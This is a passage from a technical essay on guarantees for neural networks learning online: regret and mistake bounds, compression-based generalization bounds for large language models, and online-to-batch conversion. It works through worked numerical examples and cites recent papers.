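An operator would struggle to use either result in a certificate, because both conditions concern an unknown target network. Daniely and colleagues give an algorithm that does not need to know γ or which restriction holds, but its bound is the fourth power of the original. If no network fits all the labels, a mistake bound of M becomes a regret bound of about √(MT). The computation is also impractical, because even under the two restrictions the learner tracks more than (1/γ)^(1/γ) candidates, which is 10 billion for a margin of 0.1 and 10^200 for a margin of 0.01.

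### ReLU networks and near misses

Practical networks mostly use continuous neurons, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) shows that whether the total loss can be bounded for these networks depends on how the loss function treats small errors. If every prediction that differs from the label counts as a full mistake, an adversary can force unlimited mistakes even when the networks have only two ReLU neurons and one input. With squared error, the total loss stays finite over an infinite sequence, provided that some network in the class produces every label exactly. For one hidden layer of k neurons with bounded weights, the total is at most of order k² log⁴ d.

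This is because the interval-halving attack is weaker against ReLU networks. With threshold functions, every halving forces the learner to make a full mistake. A ReLU network's output changes gradually, so the remaining candidates agree more closely as the interval shrinks. If each halving also halves their disagreement, the squared errors fall by a factor of four each time, and their sum is at most 4/3 of the first.

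A finite total squared error also limits the number of large errors. If the total is at most 5, no more than 500 predictions can ever be off by more than 0.1. This could be enough for a risk score, where small errors rarely matter.

This result depends on the limited number of neurons as well as on continuity. Doron-Arad and colleagues also consider the class of all functions with a bounded slope, for which the total squared error is finite only if the functions have a single input.

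The main weakness is the condition that some network fits every label exactly, which a single mistyped label can break. Doron-Arad and colleagues leave open what happens when the best network has a small positive loss. For general labels, Daniely and colleagues cite a 2015 regret bound by Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari that covers continuous neurons and convex losses. The bound grows as √(T log d) times a factor exponential in the depth, and its proof does not give an algorithm.

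Speed is also a problem. Doron-Arad and colleagues give a fast algorithm only for a single ReLU neuron. They leave open whether any fast learner can keep the total loss similarly small for two or more neurons.

### Wide networks near their starting weights

In *Regret Guarantees for Online Deep Control*, Chen, Minasyan and colleagues (2023) obtain a fast algorithm for deep ReLU networks that does not require any network to fit the labels. They study control problems, in which a learner steers a system such as a robot arm while an adversary disturbs it. Earlier regret guarantees for these problems covered only linear controllers.

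One comparison class contains networks with m neurons per layer whose weights lie within a distance R of one random starting point. When R is of order k³ log m/(γ√m), the class can fit any labels on any k inputs that are at least γ apart. Each layer's starting weights have a Euclidean norm of about √(2m), so for fixed k and γ, the allowed change shrinks relative to the starting weights as m grows.

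A very wide network's output is almost a linear function of its weights when they stay this close to their starting values. A loss that is convex in the output is therefore almost convex in the weights. This allows the learner to use online gradient descent, which moves the weights slightly in each round in the direction that reduces the latest loss. Online gradient descent has a √T regret bound for convex losses. Because the loss here is only almost convex, the bound has a second term, a fixed excess per round that shrinks with the network's width m as m^(−1/6), so halving it requires a network 64 times as wide.

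The class can fit arbitrary labels on k points, but the theorem requires a width that grows at least as fast as k^36, which is 10^36 for ten points. The class also excludes any network whose weights moved far from their random initial values during training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not believe this almost-linear picture fully explains why deep learning works. An operator cannot centre the class on a trained network instead, because the proof relies on properties of random weights.

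### Why fitting past data perfectly is not enough

Developers are good at training a network to fit a fixed dataset, but retraining on all past data after every round can fail as an online learning method, even with only two predictors. Suppose predictor A loses ½ in the first round and B loses nothing. In each later round, the predictor with the lower total loss so far loses 1 and the other loses 0. A learner that always uses the best predictor on past data loses 1 in every round after the first, while A and B each lose only about half as much in total.

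Exponential weights avoids this trap by spreading its weight across predictors, but it must track every one of them. A network with 1,000 weights that can each take two values has 2^1000 possible settings. The regret bound over a million rounds is only about 18,600, or 1.9% per round, but the learner would have to update 2^1000 numbers in each round.

Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, ask whether perfect training could make the computation feasible. They give the learner an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that finds the best of N predictors on any weighted collection of past data in a single step. With this oracle, a learner facing independent data needs only about log N steps. In the online game, Hazan and Koren prove that no algorithm with the oracle can guarantee an average regret below ½ in fewer than about √N steps, even against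 an oblivious adversary. For N = 2^100, the two figures are roughly 100 steps and 10^15 steps.

An algorithm in the same paper matches this limit up to logarithmic factors, so the oracle does help; the usual methods need about N steps. The lower bound applies directly to the number of steps and oracle calls, so it does not depend on unproved assumptions about how hard certain problems are to compute.

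This barrier applies to classes without any special structure, so it does not prove that neural networks are hard to learn online. Hazan and Koren point out that it does not apply to linear and convex problems. But it does mean that good training alone cannot give an efficient guarantee. An efficient method must also use some property of the networks or the data, as Chen and colleagues do by staying where the loss is almost convex.

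Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025), in *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls*, find that relying on an oracle also increases the number of mistakes. Their learner does not know the comparison class and can explore it only by submitting labelled data to the oracle, which returns the best-fitting member. When some member of a class of Littlestone dimension D is always right, a learner that knows the class can make at most D mistakes. A learner that relies on any finite number of oracle calls makes at least on the order of 2^D mistakes in the worst case. For D = 20, that is on the order of a million mistakes instead of 20.

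The exponential increase disappears if the learner knows all the inputs in advance and only the labels arrive one by one. This is roughly the case for a bank that scores a fixed list of existing customers. Even thresholds on a line then become easy to learn, and with a million known inputs the learner can make no more than about 20 mistakes. To keep halving the interval, an adversary would have to choose each input after the previous label, or fix inputs whose positions would reveal the labels.

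The ordering of the inputs, for instance which customers are riskier, may be unknown. Attias and colleagues show that a randomised learner still makes only about log T mistakes and log T oracle calls on average. *An Exponential Deterministic--Randomized Gap in ERM-Oracle Complexity for Thresholds* (2026) shows that deterministic learners need exponentially more calls for the same problem. Both results require the inputs themselves to be known in advance, so they do not help with a chatbot or a spam filter, whose future inputs are unknown.

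### The deployed network as one of the predictors

An operator who already has a good network can put it in the comparison class. For example, exponential weights can combine a frozen copy of the deployed network with a copy that keeps training on new data. The theorem uses only the predictors' losses, so the predictors can be any size and can themselves be learners. Daniely and colleagues use the same property when they run weighted majority over two of their own learning algorithms.

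For two predictors and a million rounds, the regret bound is about 589 errors, or 0.06% of the rounds. If the frozen network errs on 3% of the examples, the combined system's expected error rate is at most 3.06%, even if someone poisons the new data and training ruins the copy. If training instead lowers the copy's error rate to 1%, the combined system's expected rate is at most 1.06%.

The operator can also favour the frozen network by giving it a larger starting weight. The proof for exponential weights then bounds the regret against a predictor with starting weight w by ln(1/w)/η + ηT/8. The table shows the result over a million rounds, with η chosen to minimise the bound against the frozen network.

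| Starting weight of the frozen network | Most extra errors compared with the frozen network | Most extra errors compared with the updated copy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 589 | 589 |
| 90% | 230 | 2,620 |
| 99% | 71 | 16,300 |

At 99%, the updating system does at most 0.007% worse per round than the frozen network, but it may take much longer to benefit from a better copy.

An operator can add future versions to the comparison class in the same way. With 12 monthly releases planned, the operator can start with 13 predictors: the frozen network and, for each release, a predictor that copies the frozen network until the release date. The bound rises only to about 1,130 errors, and it covers switching to any one of the releases and keeping it.

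Including a network as strong as the one in use is a good answer to the complaint that comparison classes are weak, at least on the first day. But the class does not stay strong if the data change and no update keeps up with them. The operator also needs feedback on both networks in every round. A fraud team can get this by running both on the same transaction and later checking which was right, but a chatbot's users rate only the answer they see.

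The guarantee also limits only ordinary regret, not policy regret, so if fraudsters adapt to the updated copy, updating could still leave the company worse off than never updating.

### Competing with robust predictors

Another response keeps a rich class but relaxes the benchmark against which the learner is compared. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) counts an error for a predictor in the class whenever it mislabels the actual input or any other input within distance γ of it. The learner's errors are still only its own wrong predictions, and it competes with the predictor that has the fewest errors under the stricter count.

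The guarantee holds for every data sequence, with a regret against this benchmark of at most about

√(T × V × d × log(1 + 2/γ)),

where V is the VC dimension of the class and the inputs are lists of d numbers with length at most 1. The Littlestone dimension no longer appears.

This works because the learner can replace the inputs with a finite grid. It places grid points so that every possible input is within γ of one, and treats each input as the nearest grid point. A predictor that is right everywhere within γ of an input is also right at that grid point. The learner therefore only needs to compete with the different ways the class can label the grid. The VC dimension limits the number of these labelings, and exponential weights can handle any finite number.

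For thresholds between 0 and 1 with γ = 0.001, a grid of 500 points is enough, and the regret bound over a million rounds is about 2,690, or 0.27% per round. However, the adversary that halves intervals can still make this guarantee vacuous. After about ten rounds, all its inputs lie within 0.001 of every threshold that still fits the labels, so the benchmark also counts an error for those thresholds in every round, and its error rate approaches 100%. The bound is useful when few inputs fall close to the boundary. The operator can estimate how often that happens from past data but cannot guarantee it for the future.

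Neural networks can be accurate on ordinary images yet misclassify them after tiny, carefully chosen changes. If a network errs on 3% of unaltered images but such changes could make it err on 40%, its error rate under the relaxed benchmark is 40%. Montasser and colleagues also analyse a less demanding benchmark based on random noise, under which a predictor avoids an error if it labels slightly more than half of the noisy copies of an input correctly. The regret bound is similar, and a network that errs only under carefully chosen changes may do much better on this benchmark.

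The bounds for both benchmarks still depend on the number of inputs, and Montasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can avoid this. For a network with a VC dimension of one million and 1,000 inputs, the bound would be vacuous until the system had processed billions of examples. The grid method is also slow, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

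### Christiano's conjecture about gradient descent

Developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a few examples at a time. If SGD behaved online as though a regret bound held, operators would not need the special learners above. Christiano argues for something like this in a later essay, *Low-stakes alignment*, which concerns situations where a small number of decisions cannot do serious harm before the developers retrain the system.

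Christiano wants the system's total performance to be at most about ρk√T worse than a well-behaved model's, where ρ is the most that one decision can matter and k is the number of decisions the system makes before training on the latest data takes effect. SGD has a bound of this form when the loss is convex. Christiano accepts that the loss is not convex for neural networks, but he still expects a similar bound to hold against the "best learnable model", roughly the best model that SGD could find. He calls this argument heuristic, says the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with it, and is prepared to change his mind if new evidence goes against it.

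The conjecture cannot be true for every data sequence if the comparison class contains all networks, so it has to exclude some sequences or some networks. The adversary that Daniely and colleagues describe makes any deterministic learner, including SGD with fixed settings, err on every point of the packing. Hazan and Koren also show that online optimisation of general continuous losses can take time exponential in the number of parameters, even with a perfect oracle for past data.

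Restricting the class to learnable models excludes some networks, but "learnable" needs a definition that does not depend on how SGD performed. If a model counts as learnable only when SGD finds it during the online run, SGD has low regret almost by definition. A better test would set the benchmark separately, by recording a long stream of real data and training one network on the whole stream in shuffled order. Researchers could then compare its total loss with that of an identical network that learned from the stream in its original order. If the gap grew more slowly than the number of rounds, the result would support the conjecture for that kind of data.

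Even many successful tests of this kind would cover only streams similar to those tested. An operator who relied on them would be assuming that future data will resemble past data in some way, which any-sequence guarantees were supposed to make unnecessary. This assumption may be milder than the usual one, since SGD might adapt well to many kinds of shift. But only experiments would support it, and an adversary who studied how SGD learns could look for a sequence on which SGD fails.

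## Whether the bounds are small enough to mean anything

An operator who accepts a theorem's conditions still needs a bound small enough to act on. Most bounds for whole networks omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they give an order of magnitude but not an exact certificate. The margin bound calculations below also omit them.

Daniely and colleagues bound the number of mistakes by about 1/γ^(4L+2) for a network with L hidden layers in which every neuron has margin γ. The table shows this bound for a margin of 0.1 and how long a service with 400 million requests a day would take to receive that many requests.

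| Hidden layers | Mistake bound | Time to receive that many requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^6 | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 10^10 | 25 days |
| 3 | 10^14 | 680 years |
| 10 | 10^42 | 7 × 10^30 years |

A mistake bound is vacuous until the number of requests exceeds it. A network with one hidden layer reaches that point in four minutes, and by the end of the first day the bound limits its error rate to 0.25%. With three layers, reaching that point takes centuries. Raising the margin γ to 0.5 lowers the ten-layer bound to 4.4 × 10^12 mistakes, or 30 years of requests. But γ is the smallest margin over all neurons and all inputs, so a single input with a small margin at one neuron is enough to lower it.

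These figures also require that some network fits every label. Otherwise only the regret bound applies, which is about √(MT) for a mistake bound of M and T requests. Reducing average regret to 1% then takes 10,000 × M requests, or 25 days for one hidden layer and 680 years for two.

Learning may require far fewer mistakes than the upper bound allows. Daniely and colleagues give a lower bound for this setting of only about 1/γ², or 100 mistakes for a margin of 0.1 and at least 100 inputs. The true figure for ten layers could lie anywhere between 100 and 10^42. A better proof may lower the upper bound, but until then a certificate has to use 10^42.

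### Counting every possible network

The bound for exponential weights has no hidden constants, so it can be calculated exactly. Suppose the comparison class contains every setting of a network with a billion weights, each stored in 16 bits. Then there are N = 2^(16 billion) settings, and ln N is about 1.1 × 10^10. The average regret after T rounds is at most √(ln N / 2T), which falls to 1% after about 5.5 × 10^13 rounds. At 400 million requests a day, that takes roughly 380 years. Reaching 10% takes just under four years, and the bound exceeds 100% for the first two weeks.

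The learner must also track all N networks, and N has 4.8 billion digits. A fast algorithm for searching them would not shorten the 380 years, because the amount of data and the amount of computation are separate obstacles. The earlier network with 1,000 two-valued weights needed only a million rounds for a useful bound, but its learner had to track 2^1000 settings. The Perceptron needs very little computation per round, but if the margin is one in a million, its bound is 10^12 mistakes, which is nearly seven years of requests.

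### Giving simple networks a larger share

The 380 years come from treating every setting of the weights as equally plausible. An operator can instead give some networks a larger starting weight, as with a trusted frozen network. A systematic way is to fix a code that describes networks as strings of bits, and to give each network a starting weight of 2^(−b), where b is the length of its description in bits. If no description is the beginning of another, these starting weights add up to at most 1, by Kraft's inequality. The regret bound against a network with a b-bit description then contains b ln 2 instead of ln N. If a good billion-weight network had a description of one bit per weight, the 380 years would shrink to 24.

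Description length also leads to the strongest reply to the charge that bounds for large networks are always vacuous. Compression bounds use it to limit the expected loss of one trained network, instead of the regret of a learner that keeps updating. For independent examples and losses between 0 and 1, the argument runs as follows:

1. Fix the code before looking at the data.
2. Take any single network. The chance that its average loss on n examples understates its expected loss by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).
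3. Allow a network with a b-bit description a failure chance of δ × 2^(−b), and choose its ε to match.
4. By Kraft's inequality, the failure chances of all the networks add up to at most δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the code therefore satisfies

expected loss ≤ training loss + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Because the statement holds for all networks at once, it holds for whichever one training finds, no matter how long the search takes. If a network can be described in a million bits and is trained on 100 million examples, its expected loss is at most 5.9 percentage points above its training loss. If the description takes a billion bits, the bound is vacuous.

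### From independent documents to dependent tokens

Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The usual measure of their prediction error is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Log loss is in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits when it is base 2; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first bounds of this kind that were better than random guessing. The paper treated each document as one independent example. Its best bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing uniformly from the vocabulary. To get that bound, the researchers had to compress the model so severely that it wrote ungrammatical text. Without that compression, the bound was 70.76 bits.

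A collection of text contains far more tokens than documents, so counting tokens as examples would tighten the bound. But tokens depend on the ones before them, and the argument above assumes independence. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, replaced step 2 with an argument that allows this dependence:

1. At each position in the text, keep the preceding text fixed and imagine that the process that produced the text draws the next token again. Calculate the network's expected loss on that new draw.
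2. Subtract the network's loss on the token that actually came next. Given the preceding text, this difference is zero on average.
3. Add up the differences along the text. The running total is a martingale, like the winnings of a gambler who makes only fair bets but may choose each stake after seeing earlier results.
4. Apply Azuma's inequality, which limits how far such a total is likely to stray from zero. For differences of bounded size, the limit has the same form as for independent examples.

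The proof then divides the failure probability among models by description length, as before. Log loss has no upper limit, since a model can give the actual token a probability close to zero. Lotfi and colleagues therefore bound the loss of a smoothed model, which mixes a small share of uniform guessing into each prediction.

With this method they could certify models that write fluent text. They evaluated Meta's openly released LLaMA 2 models, compressed to about 2 bits per weight, on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. The bound was 4.28 bits per token for the model with 7 billion weights and 6.39 for the one with 70 billion, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. The larger model predicts text better, but its bound is worse because its description is ten times as long.

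### How small the certified gap has become

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, tightened the inequality itself by taking account of how much the losses vary. Their bound depends on C, the length of the model's description in nats divided by the number of training tokens. (C also contains a term for the confidence level, which is negligible at this scale.) For a vocabulary of V tokens,

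expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + √(2C) + Σ√C.

Σ is small when the model's losses stay close to their expected values under its own predictions. The older bound multiplies a term of order √C by the full range of the loss, which is at least ln V. In this bound, ln V multiplies only C, which is much smaller than √C when the description is short.

Developers often train a model on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed computing budget. The table gives the formula's values for that ratio and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, leaving out the last term, which depends on the model.

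| Bits of description per weight | C | Gap between expected and training loss, before the Σ term |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.55 | 7.1 nats per token |
| 4 | 0.14 | 2.0 nats per token |
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.64 nats per token |

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the open Pythia models, except the largest, with the weights rounded to 4 bits. The certified gap is roughly 2 nats and the training loss is about 2, so the bound on the loss is about 4 nats. This is far from vacuous, since uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8 nats, but the bound is still very loose. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to choosing evenly among about 7 tokens, and 4 nats to choosing among about 55.

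To shrink the gap further, researchers need shorter descriptions. Rounding each weight cannot go below one bit per weight, and it takes no account of how much the network has learned. In July 2026, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, described a network by its training instead of its weights. Their method uses two networks, a student and a teacher:

1. The student generates a list of candidate batches of text at random, from a known random seed.
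2. The teacher, which trains on real text, picks one candidate. The selection rule makes the chosen batch a random draw from the teacher's own distribution.
3. The code records only the position of that batch in the list.
4. The student trains on the batch, and the process repeats.

Anyone who has the seed and the recorded positions can repeat the student's training and recover its exact weights, without access to the teacher. Recording each step takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, which measures how much their predictions differ. When the predictions are similar, the accepted candidate comes early, so its position takes almost no bits to record.

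Qiu and colleagues report a code length near one bit per weight for models trained on 20 tokens per weight. They tested models with up to a billion weights on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Their bound is tighter than the 4-bit bound, even though they assumed that rounding to 4 bits does not harm the model. It also improves as models grow. Bits per weight fall steadily with size, and if that trend continued, the certified gap would shrink towards zero. The trend comes from a curve fitted to the five largest models in each experiment, so applying it to much larger networks is an extrapolation.

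One of the reported gaps, 0.26 nats for a model with 247 million weights, is easy to misread because it is measured per character. The model was trained on OpenWebText, another web collection, with a vocabulary of 96 single characters, so its roughly 5 billion training "tokens" are characters. Uniform guessing gives a loss of 4.6 nats per character, so the bound is still meaningful. But a token in an ordinary language model covers about four characters of English, so the gap amounts to roughly 1 nat per ordinary token.

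Finding the right candidates to produce these codes would take time exponential in the disagreement between teacher and student, so Qiu and colleagues instead trained the student directly on samples from the teacher and calculated how long the code would have been. This is enough for a generalization bound, because the proof only requires that a short code exists. For a model with 100 million weights, they estimate with 99% confidence that random variation changes the length by less than 1%.

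The same code could in principle set the starting weights for the exponential weights algorithm, because the decoder exists before any data arrive. That would reduce the 380 years to 24. But the learner would have to run the student's training for every possible list of positions, so the computation would still be infeasible.

### What the certified loss covers

The theorem bounds the model's expected log loss, averaged over the contexts in the training text, where a context is the text that precedes a token. The expected loss for a context is the model's average loss if the process that produced the text drew the next token again. Lotfi and colleagues say in their 2024 paper that the guarantee does not extend to different contexts. For example, if the training text contains "the patient should take", the bound covers other words that could have followed it there, but not a question from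 a new patient, which is a different context.

In the extreme case where each context allows only one next token, drawing the token again gives the same token, so the expected loss equals the training loss and no theorem is needed to show this. A model that had merely memorised the text would have an excellent certified loss but might fail on any other text.

Lotfi and colleagues reply that real text is far from this extreme, because many words have synonyms and the start of a sentence can continue in many ways. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes, using a LLaMA 2 model to draw the new tokens. The estimates had a 97.9% correlation with the models' accuracy on other tasks. This correlation is limited support, because larger GPT-2 models are better at nearly everything, so almost any measure that improves with size would correlate strongly with accuracy.

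Like any-sequence guarantees, the martingale argument does not require a fixed distribution, so the process that produces the data may drift or even react to earlier text. But the result covers only the positions in that text. A regret bound covers future rounds as long as the learner keeps updating and receives feedback, whereas a compression bound on a frozen model applies to later rounds only if the operator assumes that new text comes from the same process.

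Deployment breaks that assumption in two ways. Users write prompts that differ from web pages, and the model's own earlier output becomes part of the context for each new token. An error early in an answer can therefore produce contexts that never appeared in the training text.

The bound doesn't cover harmful behaviour either, but for a different reason. Log loss measures how well a model matches text, whether or not the text is good. If 1% of the replies to some question in the training text are abusive, the model with the lowest expected loss gives abusive replies a probability of 1%, and a model that never produced them would have a higher loss. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their bounds may not capture a model's biases. Even a gap of zero would show only that the model predicts new draws as well as it predicted the training text.

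### Whether the certified model is the one in use

Operators run models with weights rounded to 4 bits, and smoothing changes the predictions only slightly, so the models that Finzi and colleagues certified are close to usable ones. But they are base models, which only continue text. Developers usually train a base model further before release so that it answers questions and refuses some requests. Lotfi and colleagues found looser bounds for the chat versions of LLaMA 2 than for the base models, because chat training had made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. A looser bound of this kind does not mean a worse assistant, which suggests that log loss on web text is the wrong property to certify.

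Requential coding gives a bound for the student but not for the teacher, which was trained on the real data. An operator who needs a bound could deploy the student, since its performance closely follows the teacher's. Producing the student and measuring its code length takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training, or about 1.3 times if the developer has kept the teacher's intermediate versions.

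A bound can also cover an entire working system if only a small part of it varies. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) kept Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fixed and searched for a prompt for detecting hate speech. Only the prompt had to be encoded, and they used a language model to give natural-sounding prompts shorter codes. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a certified error rate of 46.8%, at 90% confidence, and an error rate of 11.2% on test data. A longer prompt, chosen for its accuracy alone, had a test error of 14.1% but a vacuous bound of 163%. An operator can use these task error rates more easily than log loss, but the theorem assumes independent examples.

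Ordinary testing gives a tighter bound even for prompts. Madras and colleagues used at most 160 examples to evaluate each prompt. If an operator chose the prompt first and then tested it on 160 fresh examples, the true error rate would be at most 8.5 percentage points above the measured one, at the same confidence. Testing has a larger advantage for language models. Ten million fresh tokens are enough to certify the average log loss of a fixed, smoothed model to within 0.01 nats with 99% confidence, because the bound for a single model chosen in advance has no description-length term. The operator can also collect those tokens from recent users, so the certificate reflects deployment conditions more closely than any bound computed on training text.

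Compression bounds are more useful when fresh data have run out. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) considers AI research agents that try many models against the same validation data, so a good score may come from repeated attempts. The agent must summarise its method in a short message, and a second system builds a model from the message and the training data. If the message has at most 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and there are 100,000 independent validation examples, the rebuilt model's expected error rate is at most about 7.4 percentage points above its validation error, with 99% confidence. This bound holds however often the agent consulted the validation data, but it does not cover the agent's original model.

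## Which predictor the guarantee covers

A small bound helps an operator only if it applies to the predictor that users interact with. An online learner changes its predictor after every round, so a million rounds produce a million predictors. A theorem about one way of using these predictors generally does not apply to another. The table lists five objects that an operator might call "the model".

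| Object | What the theory can guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole changing sequence | Average loss over the run, relative to the comparison class | Any data sequence; updates and feedback continue |
| One predictor drawn at random from the sequence | Expected loss on a new example | Independent data from one distribution |
| The average of all the predictions | Expected loss on a new example | As above, and a loss that is convex in the prediction |
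| The last predictor | Expected loss on a new example, for some algorithms only | Independent data, and usually a loss that is convex in the weights |
| A frozen copy of any one predictor | Whatever held for the original on new examples | New data from the same distribution |

A regret bound covers only the first row, and it allows any individual predictor to be bad. For example, we can modify any online learner to use a useless predictor whenever the round number is a perfect square. A run of a million rounds contains 1,000 such rounds, so the change adds at most 1,000 errors, or 0.1% of the rounds, and a regret bound that grew as √T still grows at that rate. But the last predictor of the run is useless, because a million is a perfect square.

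### From a regret bound to one predictor

Online-to-batch conversion moves from the first row of the table to the second and third. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile give a short proof in *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms*. Let h_t be the predictor the learner uses in round t, built from the first t − 1 examples, and let every loss lie between 0 and 1.

1. **Any sequence.** The operator adds up the losses during the run and divides by T. The result, A, is the learner's average loss. This step makes no assumption about the data.
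2. **Independence.** Example t is a fresh draw that had no influence on h_t, so the expected loss of h_t on it equals the risk of h_t. The differences between risk and actual loss therefore form a martingale, and Azuma's inequality limits their sum. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average risk of the T predictors is at most A + √(2 ln(1/δ) / T).
3. **Random choice.** If the operator picks one of the T predictors with equal probability, its expected risk is the average risk in step 2.
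4. **Convexity.** If the loss is a convex function of the prediction, the loss of an averaged prediction is at most the average of the separate losses, by Jensen's inequality. A predictor that outputs the average of all T predictions therefore has a risk no larger than the average in step 2.

For a million rounds and 99% confidence, the extra term in step 2 is 0.30 percentage points. If the learner erred on 3.19% of the examples during the run, the average risk of its predictors is at most 3.49%.

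The regret does not appear in this bound and matters only if the operator wants to know before the run how large A could become. After the run, A is measured, so the conversion gives an absolute error rate, but only for independent data. With such data, the operator could instead test one fixed predictor on a million fresh examples, which would halve the extra term to 0.15 points. The conversion has the advantage of using every example for both training and testing.

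An operator who picks one predictor at random can also release a useless one, even when the average risk is low. Suppose 10,000 of the million predictors are always wrong and the rest err on 2% of inputs. The average risk is 2.98%, but the operator has a 1% chance of releasing a predictor that is always wrong. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes a version that draws a new predictor for every input. Each user then faces an expected error rate of 2.98%, but the operator must store every predictor in the sequence. A million versions of a network with 7 billion 16-bit weights would fill 14 petabytes.

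Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also show how to select a single good predictor when the loss is not convex, as with yes/no mistakes. The operator scores each predictor on all the examples that arrived after it, adds a penalty that grows as those examples become fewer, and keeps the predictor with the lowest total. With high probability, the chosen predictor's risk exceeds A by at most a term of order √(log(T/δ) / T). This method needs no separate test set, but scoring a million predictors takes about 500 billion predictions.

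*Adaptive Weighted Averaging* (Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues, June 2026) improves on step 3, which chooses among the predictors with equal probability. The method tests each predictor from the first half of the run on one example from the second half, and makes those that do well more likely to be chosen. For example, suppose one predictor is right 90% of the time and another 50%. Choosing between them with equal probability gives an expected accuracy of 70%. Choosing the one that passes its single test, and tossing a coin if both pass or both fail, raises this to 78%.

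For independent data and losses between 0 and 1, their full method is never worse in expectation than giving every predictor an equal chance. It uses the second half of the data twice, since those examples also train the later predictors. Bhaskara and colleagues show that some such reuse is necessary in general. If each predictor is tested only on the round in which the learner used it, earlier outcomes influence later predictors, and every rule other than equal chances does worse in some case.

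### Averaging predictions and averaging weights

Step 4 averages predictions, which requires running every predictor on every input. A developer would prefer to average the weights, because the result is a single network. For linear predictors, both methods give the same predictions, but for neural networks the predictions can be very different.

A network with two hidden ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value of x exactly:

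|x| = relu(x) + relu(−x).

The first neuron has input weight 1 and the second has input weight −1. Swapping the two neurons gives input weights −1 and 1, and the network still computes |x|. Averaging the two networks' predictions also gives |x|, but averaging their weights gives both neurons an input weight of 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every x. If the correct label is always |x|, each original network has zero loss, while the averaged network is wrong everywhere except at x = 0.

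Jensen's inequality does not help here because the loss is convex in the prediction but not in the weights. Such examples are common because a hidden layer of ten neurons has about 3.6 million orderings that compute the same function. Successive networks from one training run are usually much closer to each other than two reordered copies are, so averaging their weights can work, but the conversion theorem does not guarantee it. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) reports that in ordinary training of large language models, the average of the weights over the whole run is "garbage", with a terrible loss or values that are not valid numbers.

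Averaging the predictions of all million networks is safe but takes a lot of computation. An operator can reduce the computation by drawing 100 of the networks at random and averaging only their outputs. By the same convexity argument, the expected risk is still no larger than the average risk, and one useless network among the hundred has little effect on the output. Each answer still takes 100 times as much computation as running a single network. For yes/no decisions, the operator can take a majority vote. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half the networks are wrong, so the vote's error rate is at most twice the networks' average. An average error rate of 3% therefore guarantees only that the vote's error rate is at most 6%.

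In some problems a mixture of predictors can also achieve a regret that no single member can. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) studies logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes/no outcome from a weighted sum of the inputs. The comparison class contains all weight vectors of length at most B. The paper cites a result that an adversary can force a regret of order √n over n rounds on any learner that always predicts with one vector from the class, if B is large enough. Exponential weights predicts with a mixture of infinitely many vectors, and its regret grows only as the logarithm of Bn.

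An operator who replaced that mixture with one of its members would lose the better bound. Keeping the mixture takes a lot of computation even for this linear model. The algorithm that Di Gennaro and colleagues propose takes on the order of B³n⁵ steps in total, or 10^18 for B = 10 and n = 1,000 rounds. That is far fewer than the 10^129 steps of the earlier method with the same regret, but 1,000 rounds is a very short deployment. A developer could train one network to imitate a mixture, but that network would be a new predictor and would need its own test.

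### Guarantees for the last predictor

Developers usually release the last network of a training run, or one close to it. Cutkosky (2019), in *Anytime Online-to-Batch Conversions, Optimism, and Acceleration*, found a small change to the standard conversion that gives the last predictor a guarantee. In each round the method takes four steps:

1. An ordinary online learner proposes weights w_t.
2. The method averages all the proposals so far to obtain x_t.
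3. It computes the gradient of the loss at x_t on a fresh example, where the standard conversion would compute it at w_t.
4. It sends this gradient to the online learner, which uses it to make the next proposal.

Let L be the expected loss, which must be convex in the weights. If the gradients are correct on average, then for any fixed weights x\*

expected value of L(x_T) − L(x\*) ≤ expected regret / T.

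Here the regret is that of the online learner on the gradients it received. The proof splits the distance from x_t to x\* into two parts. The part from w_t to x\* contributes the regret. The part from x_t to w_t is easy to control because x_t is a running average, so that

x_t − w_t = (t − 1)(x_{t−1} − x_t).

By convexity, this part is at most (t − 1) × (L(x_{t−1}) − L(x_t)). When we sum over all rounds, every L(x_t) except L(x_T) cancels, which leaves T × (L(x_T) − L(x\*)) on one side and the regret on the other.

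The bound holds for every T, so the developer can stop at any time and keep the latest average. A version that holds with probability 1 − δ requires the weights to stay in a region of diameter B and the gradients to have length at most G. This version adds 2BG√(ln(2/δ) / T) to the bound. If B and G are both 1 and δ is 1%, the added term is about 0.005 after a million rounds.

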